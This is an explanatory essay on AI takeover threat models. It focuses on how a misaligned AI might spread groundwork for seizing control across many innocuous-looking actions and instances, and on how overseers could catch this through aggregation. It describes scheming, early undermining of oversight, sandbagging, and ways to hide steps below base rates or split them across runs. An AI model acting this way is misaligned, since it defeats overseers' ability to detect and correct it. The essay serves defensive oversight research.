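# Takeover preparation spread across many innocuous actions or AI instances

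## What spread-out preparation for a takeover would be

Some AI safety researchers worry that an AI system could prepare to seize power from humans through steps so small and ordinary that nobody would object to any one of them. The steps might be spread across different tasks, days and copies of the system. A reviewer would find nothing wrong in the record of a single task, but might notice that the steps added up after comparing many records. Even then, the pattern could be missed, because well-behaved AI systems routinely take similar steps for harmless reasons. The central question is whether overseers who pool their records can recognise such preparation before the harm becomes irreversible.

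### Terms

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A system that deletes the wrong file while trying to follow its instructions is not misaligned, because it has the right aim but lacks skill.

A *takeover* happens when AI systems gain control that humans can no longer reverse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a review of how modern training methods might produce misaligned systems, similarly describes how such systems "might irreversibly undermine human control over the world". A serious hack or a long outage is not a takeover if people can restore what they lost.

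Most of the discussion concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps instead of answering one question. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2022) describes the relevant ability as making and executing plans in pursuit of objectives. A *run* is one agent's work on one task, from instruction to finish, with its own record. An *instance* is one running copy of a model. Instances of a model share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. A company may have thousands of instances working at once, with no common memory unless someone builds one.

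*Groundwork* means steps that do little harm themselves but make a later takeover easier or more likely to succeed. Humans are still in charge during the groundwork and can undo all of it if they find it in time. Groundwork is hard for an overseer to identify because the same step may be groundwork in one run and sloppiness in another, depending on the aim behind it, and a run's record may not show that aim.

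### Where the worry comes from

In his March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejects the picture of one malicious machine catching its makers by surprise. Half of the essay concerns systems that seek influence. Developers train a model by searching through vast numbers of possible behaviours and keeping those that score well. A system that seeks influence and understands its situation will also score well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. If overseers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence.

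Christiano expected such systems to gain influence at first by being useful and "looking as innocuous as possible". They might sell good services or give policy advice sensible enough that people keep asking for it. Their incentives would change once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. He did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. He also noted that good oversight has a drawback, because people who stop every small failure early may never see the medium-sized one that would prompt a wider response.

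Christiano's systems need no common plan, but Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about AI risk on the blog Cold Takes, considered AIs acting together in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagined an AI about as able as a human who works remotely, and estimated that the computing power used to train it could also run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky assumed a hostile motive in order to explore what would follow from it. The AIs in his scenario are "mostly behaving themselves" while their numbers and their role in the economy grow, much as rebels avoid attacking alone and failing, and wait until they have a real chance of winning together.

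*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, found Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but doubted that it depended on such enormous numbers of copies. Numbers matter differently for spread-out preparation, because the more runs there are, the less of the groundwork each one has to do.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) comes closest to describing this groundwork. He defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training because it expects this to bring power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer might engage in what he calls early undermining, which means working against human efforts at alignment, control and coordination while AIs are still too weak to escape or take over. Carlsmith finds this especially frightening because the AI would choose the flaws in its work to help a later takeover, whereas ordinary bad work aims to impress the reviewer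 and may happen to contain flaws.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) studies a different problem, in which a person splits a harmful request into harmless-looking ones, so the plan is the person's rather than the AI's. Sandbagging, Carlsmith's term for an AI quietly doing its assigned work badly, is also a separate subject, because bad work doesn't necessarily bring a takeover closer.

### The argument in five premises

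These writings supply the parts of an argument with five premises:

1. A capable AI could have a motive to prepare for a takeover before it is able to carry one out.
2. It could divide the groundwork into small steps.
3. Each step could pass review.
4. Separate instances could serve one plan.
5. Oversight judges the steps separately, or puts them together too late.

If all five hold, a misaligned AI could finish preparing for a takeover without reviewers finding a problem. The overseers' first solid evidence might be the takeover itself, or something that happened after the *point of no return*, when humans can no longer undo the harm even if they discover what the AI has done.

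"Capable" means roughly that the AI can make long plans and hide them from its overseers. The International AI Safety Report 2026 links loss of control to much the same abilities, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

The argument fails if any premise is false, but what overseers would gain depends on which premise it is. If groundwork cannot be divided below a certain size, ordinary review of single runs has something to catch, and nobody needs to pool runs. If it divides well but instances cannot serve one plan, a single instance would have to take all the steps, and overseers could follow that instance. The premise about oversight is unusual because overseers can choose to make it false. A company cannot simply decide what its models aim at, but it can start judging many runs together instead of one at a time,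 a practice known as *aggregation*. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about whether aggregation would work, and work soon enough.

Some of this depends more on circumstances than on the AI. In what Christiano calls a low-stakes situation, where any few decisions matter little, overseers have time to retrain a model that behaves badly. Coordination between instances is no longer purely theoretical, since hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

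The sections that follow test each premise. The motive comes first, because without it there is no groundwork to find.

### Why an AI might prepare, and why it might not

Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, groups the conditions for an AI to have a motive to seek power into agency, motivation and incentives. First, the AI must plan, stick to its plans, and understand the world well enough to see routes to power. Second, it must care about outcomes, and over a long enough time for power to be useful. Third, its incentives must favour going rogue, his term for seeking power in problematic ways that its developers did not intend.

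He expects agents that satisfy the conditions on agency and motivation, or something close to them, to arrive by default. The time horizon is the shakiest part, since many of the tasks people want done are short. On incentives he finds the argument "much less clear". The AI has to compare its best rogue option with its best alternative, and Carlsmith breaks that comparison into parts that one can write as an inequality. Going rogue is the better choice if

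p × S + (1 − p) × F − C > A

Here p is the AI's estimate of its chance of success, S is the value it places on the power it would gain, F is the value it places on the outcome if the attempt fails, C is how much it minds the actions required along the way, and A is the value of its best alternative. Carlsmith draws this as a diagram and cautions that it leaves some things out. Older arguments for AI power-seeking often assumed a system so strong that it could take over easily and by many routes. In that case p is close to 1, and C hardly matters because the AI can choose a route it does not mind, so the attempt is worthwhile to the AI if S exceeds A. For weaker systems, p, F and C matter too.

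A single small step of preparation takes little effort and has an innocent explanation if someone notices it, so failure leaves the AI barely worse off than if it had done nothing. An AI might therefore find such a step worthwhile even when an open takeover attempt would be a terrible bet. But one step also achieves very little. If a takeover needs 200 steps, the first is wasted unless the other 199 follow, perhaps over months in which the developers retrain or replace the model.

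In 2023, Carlsmith considered a version of this difficulty in which only a later model in an imagined series can escape. An earlier model has reason to help only if it expects the later one to share its aims or to help it in return. Carlsmith thought that models with similar designs and training might well end up with similar aims. He was less convinced that AIs only somewhat more capable than humans could make elaborate bargains with systems that do not exist yet.

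The risk of discovery is another reason for a schemer not to prepare. If humans caught a schemer undermining them early on, they could study it and use the case to warn others. Carlsmith therefore thinks schemers might avoid all misbehaviour until they are extremely confident that nobody will notice, and they may struggle to become that confident while humans are actively testing for misalignment. This seems right for bold moves, but the argument is weaker for steps that look like everyday carelessness. A cautious schemer might therefore take small steps or none, and overseers can't tell from this argument which to expect.

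In 2023, Carlsmith's overall estimate was about a 25% chance that a goal-directed model, somewhat better than human level, aware of its own situation and trained by standard methods, would be performing well in training in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power. He said the number came from his gut. By this estimate, such a model is more likely not to scheme, and one that does scheme would not necessarily prepare for a takeover.

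*Partial value takeover without world takeover* suggests that an AI with odd values that is too weak to conquer the world has better options than hiding its aims and betting on total power later. It can argue for its values openly, as people do, and shift the world a little. On this view, a small share of influence is worth roughly a small share of the future, and taking everything brings no extra benefit. The essay presents this as a passing thought, but it is a good objection to the assumption that misaligned AIs will hide their aims until they can take over. It is less reassuring about spread-out action, because one of its own examples is an AI that talks with billions of people every day and subtly takes its values for granted, gaining influence through many innocuous conversations.

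Experiments provide some evidence about motive but little about preparation. *Rogue AI Moves Three Steps Closer* (Salib, 2025) describes two evaluations from late 2024 in which leading models sometimes resisted human efforts to alter their behaviour but weren't capable enough to succeed. Those models are long out of date, and resisting a change is a much shorter task than preparing a takeover.

So a capable AI *could* have a motive to prepare for a takeover, but nothing here shows that most such systems would. Overseers cannot find out whether a model has this motive by asking it or running ordinary tests, because a scheming model would try to pass them. This is a large part of why records of what agents actually do matter so much.

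### An invented firm

Suppose a firm has 10,000 agent runs a day, each with its own record. In 1% of runs, an agent keeps an access permission after its task has ended, for ordinary reasons. This 1% is the *base rate*, which is how often well-behaved agents take a given kind of step anyway. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a paper on tracing agents back to the people responsible for them, describes ordinary reasons of this kind. Well-meaning operators misconfigure their agents or give them mandates that are too broad, and some agents act outside their assigned scope.

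The firm should therefore expect about 100 kept permissions a day, or 36,500 a year, even if none of its AIs are misaligned. If a takeover needed 200 more, it would add only as many as the firm's well-behaved agents produce in two days.

If all 200 came on one day, that day's count would rise from about 100 to about 300. Spread over 20 days, they would add ten a day and raise the share of runs with a kept permission from 1% to 1.1%. Spread over 200 days, they would add one a day and raise the share to 1.01%. A reviewer who found a kept permission in that last case, and knew nothing else about it, would be right to put the odds of an ordinary cause at 100 to 1.

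A real firm might make every permission expire when the task ends, and for this step it probably should. The kept permission represents any step that a firm cannot forbid outright because honest work sometimes requires it. The example deliberately leaves some details open, including how many days the 200 steps take and whether they share anything, such as a user or a project, that would let someone pick them out from the rest.

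## Low-stakes and high-stakes decisions

In the invented firm, a single kept permission does almost no damage, and the firm can withdraw it at any time. Many mistakes by AI agents are like this, so developers can let them happen, notice them and train the model to stop. In 2021, Christiano set out the conditions under which this approach is good enough. Groundwork for a takeover is hard to classify under these conditions, because the firm can tolerate each step when it happens, but the steps increase the damage that a later decision can do.

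### Christiano's definition

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the model. Translating product reviews is probably low-stakes, since even a week of bad translations does limited damage. Controlling the safety valves of a chemical plant is high-stakes, because a few bad decisions can do severe or irreversible harm before anyone can correct them.

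In a low-stakes situation, AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from humans. If they tried, developers could retrain them before anything irreversible happened. The stakes depend on the situation rather than the AI's aims, so both thoroughly misaligned and well-behaved AIs can work in either kind.

The formal version concerns an AI that makes a series of decisions and produces an output y at each time t. It uses four symbols:

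- U[t](y) is the expected utility if the AI outputs y at time t and behaves well ever after. Expected utility means how well things go on average, by the standards of the people the AI is supposed to serve.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is a limit on how much one decision can matter. Whatever two outputs the AI is choosing between, their values of U[t] differ by at most ρ.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. Developers can train the AI on everything up to time t before it makes decision t + k.
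- T is the total number of decisions.

The goal is for the AI to do almost as well as a well-behaved AI would have done, with a total loss within

O(ρk√T)

The O means "at most some fixed multiple of". Suppose that multiple is 1, ρ is 1, k is 10, T is 10,000, and everything people care about is worth 1,000,000 units. The AI may then lose up to 1 × 10 × 100 = 1,000 units, or 0.1% of the total. After 40,000 decisions, it may lose up to 2,000 units. This limit only doubles when the number of decisions quadruples, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls as decisions accumulate.

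If one decision can lose 1,000 units instead of 1, the permitted loss after 10,000 decisions is 1,000,000 units, which is the entire value at stake. An AI could then meet the goal and still ruin its users. The bound is useful only when ρk, roughly the damage an AI can do before developers retrain it, is small compared with that value.

Both ρ and k depend on what one counts as a decision. If the invented firm counts each run as one decision and retrains its model every night, k is 10,000. For the first 100 million runs, or about 27 years, the bound ρk√T is then larger than ρT, the loss from getting every decision as wrong as possible, so it is no help. If the firm counts a whole day's runs as one decision, k is 1 and the bound becomes useful within days, but ρ must then cover the worst that a day's 10,000 runs could do together. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau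 and colleagues, 2025) applies Christiano's bound to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and leaves open what should count as one action.

### Why retraining can be enough

Christiano's assumption that the AI behaves well after time t is useful because it lets overseers limit the total loss without predicting the AI's future conduct. The loss from each decision is U[t] for the output a well-behaved AI would have given, minus U[t] for the output the AI actually gave. Each comparison starts where the previous one ended, so these losses add up exactly to the total loss. Overseers can therefore keep the total small by keeping the average loss per decision small.

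When the stakes are low, developers keep the average harm small by retraining the model. They score its outputs and train it to produce harmful ones less often. If the AI's work changes, perhaps because the firm takes on a new kind of customer, the model may do badly until developers train it on the new cases. They don't have to anticipate those cases, as they would if the stakes were high, because each mistake along the way does little harm (at most ρ).

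This works only if the overseers can judge the outputs. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute U[t] exactly, since some decisions depend on facts that emerge only years later, so he asks only for an AI that does as well in expectation as a well-behaved one. Standard training methods provably meet this kind of bound only when the loss is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped. The loss of a large neural network is not convex, and Christiano relies on a less formal argument that training will behave similarly.

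Buhl and colleagues consider what happens when the scores are sometimes wrong. In their proposal, two AI systems debate whether an answer is right, with a human or a simulated human as judge, so that people can score work they could not assess alone. If the AI still makes mistakes in a fraction ε′ of cases after this training, the bound becomes

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

The new term grows in proportion to T, because further training does not remove a mistake that goes unpunished. In a firm with 10,000 runs a day, an ε′ of 0.1% would mean ten such mistakes a day, or 200 in 20 days. That many unrelated mistakes may be tolerable, but the takeover in the earlier example also needed 200 steps.

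Christiano warned that low stakes do not guarantee a good outcome. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. No single decision matters much, but the situation can still deteriorate through steps that humans do not understand. Retraining would not help, because overseers who cannot tell a good step from a bad one don't know what to train against.

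When stakes are high, a low average loss is not enough, because a single mistake can be irreparable. Learning theorists usually count it as success if the total loss grows only with √T, since the average loss per decision then shrinks towards zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that this goal assumes every mistake can be recovered from. They instead multiply together each decision's chance of avoiding catastrophe. If each of 200 decisions is 99.9% safe, the chance of getting through all of them is only about 82%.

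The proposed solution is for the AI to ask a human mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. In the worst case it has to ask constantly, but when the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, it can ask less and less often. A power-seeking AI can choose not to ask, so this helps mainly with honest mistakes.

Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* draws a related distinction between concentrated threats, which a small number of AI actions can bring about, and diffuse threats, which mostly require an AI to take many bad actions. One action in a concentrated threat may be enough to incriminate the AI, but each action in a diffuse threat is usually only weak evidence against it.

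### How groundwork raises the stakes

Groundwork fits neither class neatly. Christiano's definition does not mention groundwork, so what follows is an inference from it.

To find U[t] for the decision to keep one of the firm's 200 permissions, an overseer has to assume that the AI behaves well from then on. A well-behaved AI would not abuse the permission and would probably hand it back. The expected loss from keeping it is therefore tiny, perhaps 0.01 units for the slight chance that an outside hacker finds it first, and the total for all 200 is 2 units. If 200 permissions are enough for an agent to lock the firm's staff out of their own systems for good, a loss of 1,000,000 units, that entire loss is counted against the last decision, when the agent uses them.

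The charges still add up to the right total, but the most harm one decision can do has risen from perhaps 1 unit, when the AI held one spare permission, to 1,000,000 units, when it holds 200. If ρ[t] is the most harm one decision can do at time t, Christiano's ρ has to be at least as large as every ρ[t], including those that come after the groundwork. A firm that measured ρ[t] on the first day and used it as ρ would set ρ too low by a factor of a million.

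A low-stakes situation can therefore become high-stakes, even if nobody intended the change and the overseers judged the stakes correctly when they deployed the AI. They would not learn from the 200 small penalties that this judgement was out of date. Training would do little to discourage the habit, since each step is penalised by only a hundredth of a unit. It would strongly discourage the lockout, but only after it had happened, when the firm might no longer be able to train anything. Some groundwork could also increase k. If a few of the permissions cover the systems that the firm uses for retraining, a later decision might delay the correction of all the others.

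Buhl and colleagues face much the same difficulty when they count bad actions. They define Z as the smallest number of individually bad actions that would cause an unacceptable outcome. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then the developers reset everything. Part of the safety case is that the agent cannot take Z bad actions within that period.

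Suppose that Z is five and the agent makes one undetected mistake per period on average. A single period will rarely contain five mistakes, but if mistakes survive the reset, five will accumulate in two and a half days on average. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might interfere with the reset, that separate periods might serve one plan because the same model works in all of them, and that Z may fall as the model becomes more capable. They are still looking for ways to catch "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful errors".

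Groundwork also lowers Z. Once an agent in the invented firm holds 200 permissions, Z is one. The reset is a strong defence because it returns Z to its starting value every 12 hours, but an ordinary firm cannot reset its contracts, customer records and permissions in this way.

It might seem better to judge the situation an AI has created as well as its actions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, split an AI's total loss into an action-based part and a state-based part. The action-based part compares what the AI does with what a mentor would do in the same situation. The state-based part compares the situations the AI reaches with those the mentor would have reached, according to how well the mentor would do in each. They also criticise measures under which an AI that has ruined everything counts as successful from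 then on, because all its remaining options are equally bad.

In the invented firm, the state-based loss would be large on every day after the lockout. Before the lockout it would be close to zero, because a trustworthy mentor with 200 spare permissions would keep working normally. The permissions add danger only if someone means to misuse them, and the calculation leaves out that possibility.

### Scoring a step by what the AI will actually do

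One objection is that the whole problem comes from assuming the AI will behave well. A better score for keeping the permissions would account for any later misuse by a misaligned AI.

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about how to judge an act when the agent will not follow through on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates it with Professor Procrastinate, whom a student asks to review a paper. The best outcome is that she agrees and reviews it, and the worst is that she agrees and never does. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else. If she agreed, she would not review it. Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her. Actualists think she should decline, because of what she would do after agreeing. Christiano's U[t] resembles the possibilist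 view, and the objection to it is an actualist one.

Machine learning has a formal version of the problem. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) studies programs that learn to make a series of linked choices, such as labelling each word in a sentence as a noun or a verb. One way to score a choice is by the result when a reference policy, which may be an existing set of rules, makes all the remaining choices. In one of the paper's examples, two opening choices score equally well because the reference policy would finish perfectly after either. The program takes the second one and then goes wrong half the time at the next choice, where the reference policy would not have, so it performs poorly despite its perfect scores.

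Chang and colleagues recommend scoring a program's choices partly by how the program itself would continue. They also let the program act on its own choices during training, so that it makes mistakes and learns from them. This is sensible for labelling words, since a wrong label does no lasting damage and the program can try again. The approach does not carry over to takeover attempts, because developers may get no chance to retrain the AI after one succeeds.

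An overseer who scored a kept permission by the AI's actual future conduct would have to know what the AI will do with it, and what later models will do with it if the firm replaces this one. The overseer would also have to know which permissions other instances already hold, how many more they will collect, and whether anyone will withdraw them first. *Probabilism*, a paper on the philosophers' dispute, proposes another position for agents whose future choices are still open. An overseer would likewise have to work with probabilities.

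Small differences in these guesses greatly change the expected loss. If the overseer thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that this permission will be decisive in a takeover, the expected loss from keeping it is 100 units. If the chance is 1 in 100 million, the expected loss is 0.01 units, the same as for ordinary carelessness. The overseer probably can't tell from the run's record which figure is closer. Retraining also makes the calculation circular, because it changes the behavior the overseer is trying to predict. An overseer who knew that the AI would attempt a takeover would not need scores and could simply shut it down.

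Even with perfect foresight, the charges might not match the loss. Suppose the AI collects 250 permissions when 200 are enough. Without any one of them it would still have 249, so each permission gets a charge of zero. If it collects exactly 200 and would not replace a missing one, every permission is necessary and gets the full charge of 1,000,000 units. The charges then total 200 million units for a loss of 1 million. Under Christiano's definition the charges always match the loss, which is a good reason to keep it for judging single decisions.

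The objection is right that overseers need something besides U[t]. The most workable option is to estimate ρ[t] by asking how much damage a hostile AI could do with its next decision, given everything all the instances now hold. Overseers can attempt this without knowing the AI's goals. Buhl and colleagues are similarly cautious in assuming that each of their agent's mistakes has the worst possible result. The drawback is that the firm would have to treat its well-behaved agents as potential attackers too, and those agents keep about 36,500 permissions a year.

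### How many actions, how fast and how reversible

Labels such as "high-stakes" and "diffuse" conflate three things that can vary independently: how many actions an AI needs to cause harm, how quickly the harm follows, and how far people can undo it.

| Case | Actions needed | How fast harm follows | Whether people can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow institutional drift | Very many, with no final act | It builds up over years | Easily at first, then with more and more difficulty |
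| Groundwork and a decisive act | Many nearly harmless ones, then a harmful one | Possibly within minutes of the last act | Yes before the last act, perhaps never after it |
| A corrupted dataset | One | Months later | Yes, if someone notices in time |

Drift could occur, for example, in a benefits office that uses AI agents to redraft its rules. Each redraft moves a few more decisions from staff to software, for reasons a sensible manager would accept. After some years, nobody on the staff can run the office without the agents, yet there was never a final act for a reviewer to block. Each redraft does a little lasting harm, which counts as a small but real loss under Christiano's definition. These small losses add up to the whole loss even if ρ[t] never rises.

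The weak point here is the overseers' ability to judge the redrafts, as Christiano warned. If they could judge them, they would have years to retrain the agents. But the change also becomes harder to reverse as experienced staff leave, and it may become irreversible without anything unusual happening.

When an AI spreads its groundwork over many small steps before a decisive act, the firm may have months to withdraw the permissions its agents have kept, but only minutes to respond once an agent uses them. Suppose the firm retrains its model every 30 days. An AI that spreads 200 steps over 20 days can finish before the firm retrains it. If it spreads them over 200 days, the firm retrains it six times, but retraining helps only if someone has identified the kept permissions as a problem. Whether the firm can use those months depends on how much its overseers can learn from many weak signals,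 and on whether they recognise the pattern before the harm becomes irreversible.

A reader's comment under the Redwood Research essay gives the example of an AI producing a corrupted dataset that would make the next generation of models misaligned. This single action might be disastrous, but the developers do not need to stop the AI immediately, because they have plenty of time to check the data carefully before training the new model.

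Under Christiano's definition, the stakes in this case depend, oddly, on whether the AI knows afterward what it did. If it knew and behaved well from then on, it would warn the developers, and the corruption would do almost no harm. If it had no memory or record of what it did, it could not warn them, and that one decision might account for the whole loss. The developers could still discard the new model and train another on clean data if they discovered the problem before giving the model control they could not take back.

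## What makes an action innocuous

Each of the 200 kept permissions in the invented firm is innocuous in the sense that it does almost no harm. But people also call an action innocuous when it gives them no reason to suspect whoever took it, or when it was the right thing to do. An overseer who confuses these meanings might trust an AI only because it has done no damage so far.

### Harmless, unsuspicious and correct

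An action is *harmless* if it makes nothing worse by itself. It is *unsuspicious* if a misaligned AI would be no more likely to take it than a well-behaved one. It is *correct* if it is exactly what a well-behaved agent would have done in the same situation.

Suppose an agent that should be translating a manual tries to open the payroll files, and the system refuses. The attempt is harmless but suspicious. Another agent misreads an ambiguous instruction and deletes a week of customer records. This harms the firm, but if well-behaved agents misread such instructions just as often, the mistake is not evidence of bad intent. A third agent pays a convincingly forged invoice. The firm loses the money, but the payment was correct because any careful agent would have made it.

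Keeping a permission is harmless but incorrect, because the agent should have handed it back. Whether it is suspicious depends on how often misaligned agents do it compared with aligned ones. If both kept permissions in 1% of runs, a kept permission would not be evidence about the agent's aims. If misaligned agents did so in 2% of runs and aligned agents in 1%, it would be slightly suspicious.

A correct action can be suspicious when a task has several good answers, as many tasks do. Suppose three suppliers offer equally good deals and well-behaved agents choose among them at random. An agent that picks the first supplier has done nothing wrong. But if misaligned agents always picked that supplier, they would be three times as likely as well-behaved agents to do so, and the choice would be weak evidence against the agent. When only one action is correct, taking it isn't suspicious, because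 well-behaved agents always take it and a misaligned AI can't take it more often than that.

### Harm that exists only in the sum

A well-known thought experiment in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) concerns acts that are harmless individually but terrible together. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, who are already in mild pain. At first, each torturer turns the switch on one victim's instrument a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but ends up in severe pain. Then each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's instrument. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

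Parfit held that these Harmless Torturers act just as wrongly as they did in the Bad Old Days, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. The opposing view, he argued, assumes that only an act's own effects can make it wrong. This assumption fails when two people shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed. Neither shooter makes a difference, given what the other does, so the assumption absurdly implies that neither acted wrongly.

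His principle for the torturers also requires that each of them knows the facts and believes that enough others will act. By that test, an agent that keeps a permission through carelessness isn't to blame for a later lockout. An agent is to blame if it keeps the permission expecting other instances to do the same and knowing what the permissions make possible together.

Parfit also needed a way to decide which acts belong to the set. In one of his cases, someone tricks a man into drinking poison, and a second person kills him before the poison works. The man would have lived if the poisoner, the killer and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but that doesn't make Astaire one of the culprits. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

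This rule helps less with the AI that collects 250 permissions when 200 would be enough for a lockout. Skipping any 51 of those steps would have prevented the lockout, so a vast number of groups tie for smallest, with no reason to prefer one. Parfit noticed the same difficulty in a rescue where five people do the work of four, and he handled such cases by asking what each person had reason to believe. An overseer usually has records of agents' actions but no direct access to their beliefs.

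A leading objection is that cases like the Harmless Torturers are impossible. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines asking the victim whether he is in pain at each setting of the machine. He says no when no switches are on and yes when all thousand are. If he could never feel the difference between one setting and the next, his answer could never change. So at least one switch must make a difference he can feel.

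Kagan thinks many other cases have a trigger too. He describes a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more birds, so the expected harm of a purchase is one bird's suffering. On this view, an act is wrong because of its own expected harm, and nobody needs to judge sets of acts. Parfit later abandoned the appeal to sets, writing in *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, that "we never need to appeal to these effects".

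Gunnemyr objects to Kagan's argument about pain that the thresholds might not be perceptible, in which case crossing one need not cause the kind of harm Kagan has in mind. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, avoids relying on what the victim reports. He compares two lotteries over the levels of a machine that causes discomfort, one drawing a level from 0 to 999 and the other from 1 to 1,000. If no level were worse than the one just below it, switching from the first lottery to the second could not make the victim worse off, because it raises every possible result by only one level. But the overall effect of the switch is to replace a 1 in 1,000 chance of no discomfort with an equal chance of horrible discomfort, which is plainly worse. Elga concludes that either some single steps do make the victim worse off, or an act can be wrong even if it is guaranteed to make nobody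 worse off.

The philosophers disagree about why each torturer is to blame, but they agree that the victims are in agony. Kagan's approach gives an overseer reason not to dismiss a step merely because it will probably have no effect. Parfit similarly warned that if nuclear engineers ignored every one-in-a-million risk, then with enough reactors and components there would soon be a catastrophe. But expected harm is much easier to calculate for buying chickens than for an AI's steps. If the crates are twice as large, a given purchase is half as likely to trigger an order, but the order does twice the harm, so the customer doesn't need to know the crate size. An overseer can't use this shortcut for the permissions an AI keeps, most of which never contribute to any harm.

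McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, shows why it matters where small harms fall. In his version, each shock is just barely perceptible. He imagines a thousand people who each give one such shock to each of their own thousand victims, so that a million people each feel one tiny pain. Each of these people causes as much total pain as a Harmless Torturer, but McMahan considers their acts less seriously wrong because they don't contribute to anyone's agony. Similarly, an overseer who only counts spare permissions would miss that 200 of them may be enough for a lockout if they are on the systems that control staff access, but may only be a nuisance if they are spread across 200 unrelated systems.

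McMahan also argues that it doesn't matter whether the rest of the pain comes from collaborators. One of Parfit's torturers works alone and adds an imperceptible amount to pain that has natural causes. Parfit was inclined to think this wrong but knew many people who disagreed, and McMahan thinks it is just as bad as what a Harmless Torturer does. Similarly, in the invented firm, well-behaved agents keep permissions too. If other instances can use those permissions, a misaligned AI may have to add only a few of its own. Overseers therefore need to know about all the spare permissions, including those that honest agents kept by accident.

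### Information that exists only in the sum

Pieces of information that are trivial separately can also be important together. American courts have considered this in disputes over the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request records from federal agencies. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of certain researchers who worked on its MKULTRA research project, and of their institutions. Someone who knew the project well could have identified a researcher from an institution's name, even though the name may look harmless.

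Lawyers call this reasoning the mosaic theory. In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, Pozen (2005) described it as a principle of intelligence gathering that items nearly useless alone can become significant in combination. He considered the theory essentially valid but objected that agencies applied it in ways that nobody could disprove and that invited abuse and overbreadth. Agencies had begun to assert it more aggressively after 11 September 2001, and he wanted judges to examine their claims more closely.

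Suppose an agency refuses to release a canteen menu because an enemy might combine it with something else. The person asking for the menu doesn't know what else the enemy has, so they can't show that it is safe to release. The agency could use the same argument to withhold any document. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) observes that the mosaic theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but that people usually offer it as an argument.

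The theory has also spread from secrecy to surveillance. Just Security, a website on law and national security, reports that two Supreme Court justices supported a version that considers how long the government monitors someone and how much it gathers. An AI overseer is in a similar position to the government in those cases, because it is the one combining the separate pieces of information.

An overseer who pools records can make the mistake that Pozen describes. The firm's 10,000 daily runs form about 50 million pairs. If one pair in a million looks sinister by coincidence, the overseer will find about 50 sinister-looking pairs a day even if none of the firm's AIs are misaligned. Any of these could be part of a plan, but so could any other pair. To make the suspicion testable, the overseer has to specify a worrying combination in advance, explain what an AI could do with it, and find out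 how often well-behaved agents produce it. If the combination appears no more often than that, the overseer has a reason to drop the suspicion.

### Three kinds of groundwork

*Groundwork by excess* consists of steps that agents take too often, such as keeping the 200 extra permissions in the invented firm. Each step is weak evidence of misalignment because misaligned agents take it more often than well-behaved ones, and this evidence adds up, much as the pain does in Parfit's example.

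*Groundwork by combination* consists of steps that each occur at their normal rate but are combined in an abnormal way. An extreme example is a secret key split into two halves, each random by itself. Suppose the key to a safe is the single digit 4. The owner picks a random digit, say 9, and writes it on one slip of paper. On a second slip she writes 5, because 9 + 5 = 14, which ends in 4. If she had picked 0, she would have written 4 on the second slip. Each possible first digit leads to a different second digit, so either slip alone is equally likely to show any digit.

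A thief who finds only the slip with the 5 still has just a 1 in 10 chance of guessing the key, while a thief with both slips can open the safe. Collecting the first slips from a million safes wouldn't help either, because they would just be random digits. Unlike a kept permission in the excess case, a single slip provides no evidence until someone combines it with the other slip.

Real groundwork is unlikely to be so tidy. Suppose the firm has 1,000 projects. In ten of them, an agent has kept permission to register new suppliers, and in ten an agent has kept permission to approve payments. Anyone with both permissions could invent a supplier and pay it, which is why accountants usually give these powers to different people. If the two permissions were unrelated, the firm would expect to find both in only 0.1 projects (1,000 × 1% × 1%). Finding both in five projects would be very strange,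 but a reviewer who counted each permission separately would find the usual ten of each and see nothing wrong.

But 0.1 is right only if the permissions are unrelated. Some honest projects, such as setting up a purchasing department, need both, and agents on those projects may forget to return either one. The firm has to measure how often well-behaved agents combine the permissions, because it can't calculate this from each permission's base rate.

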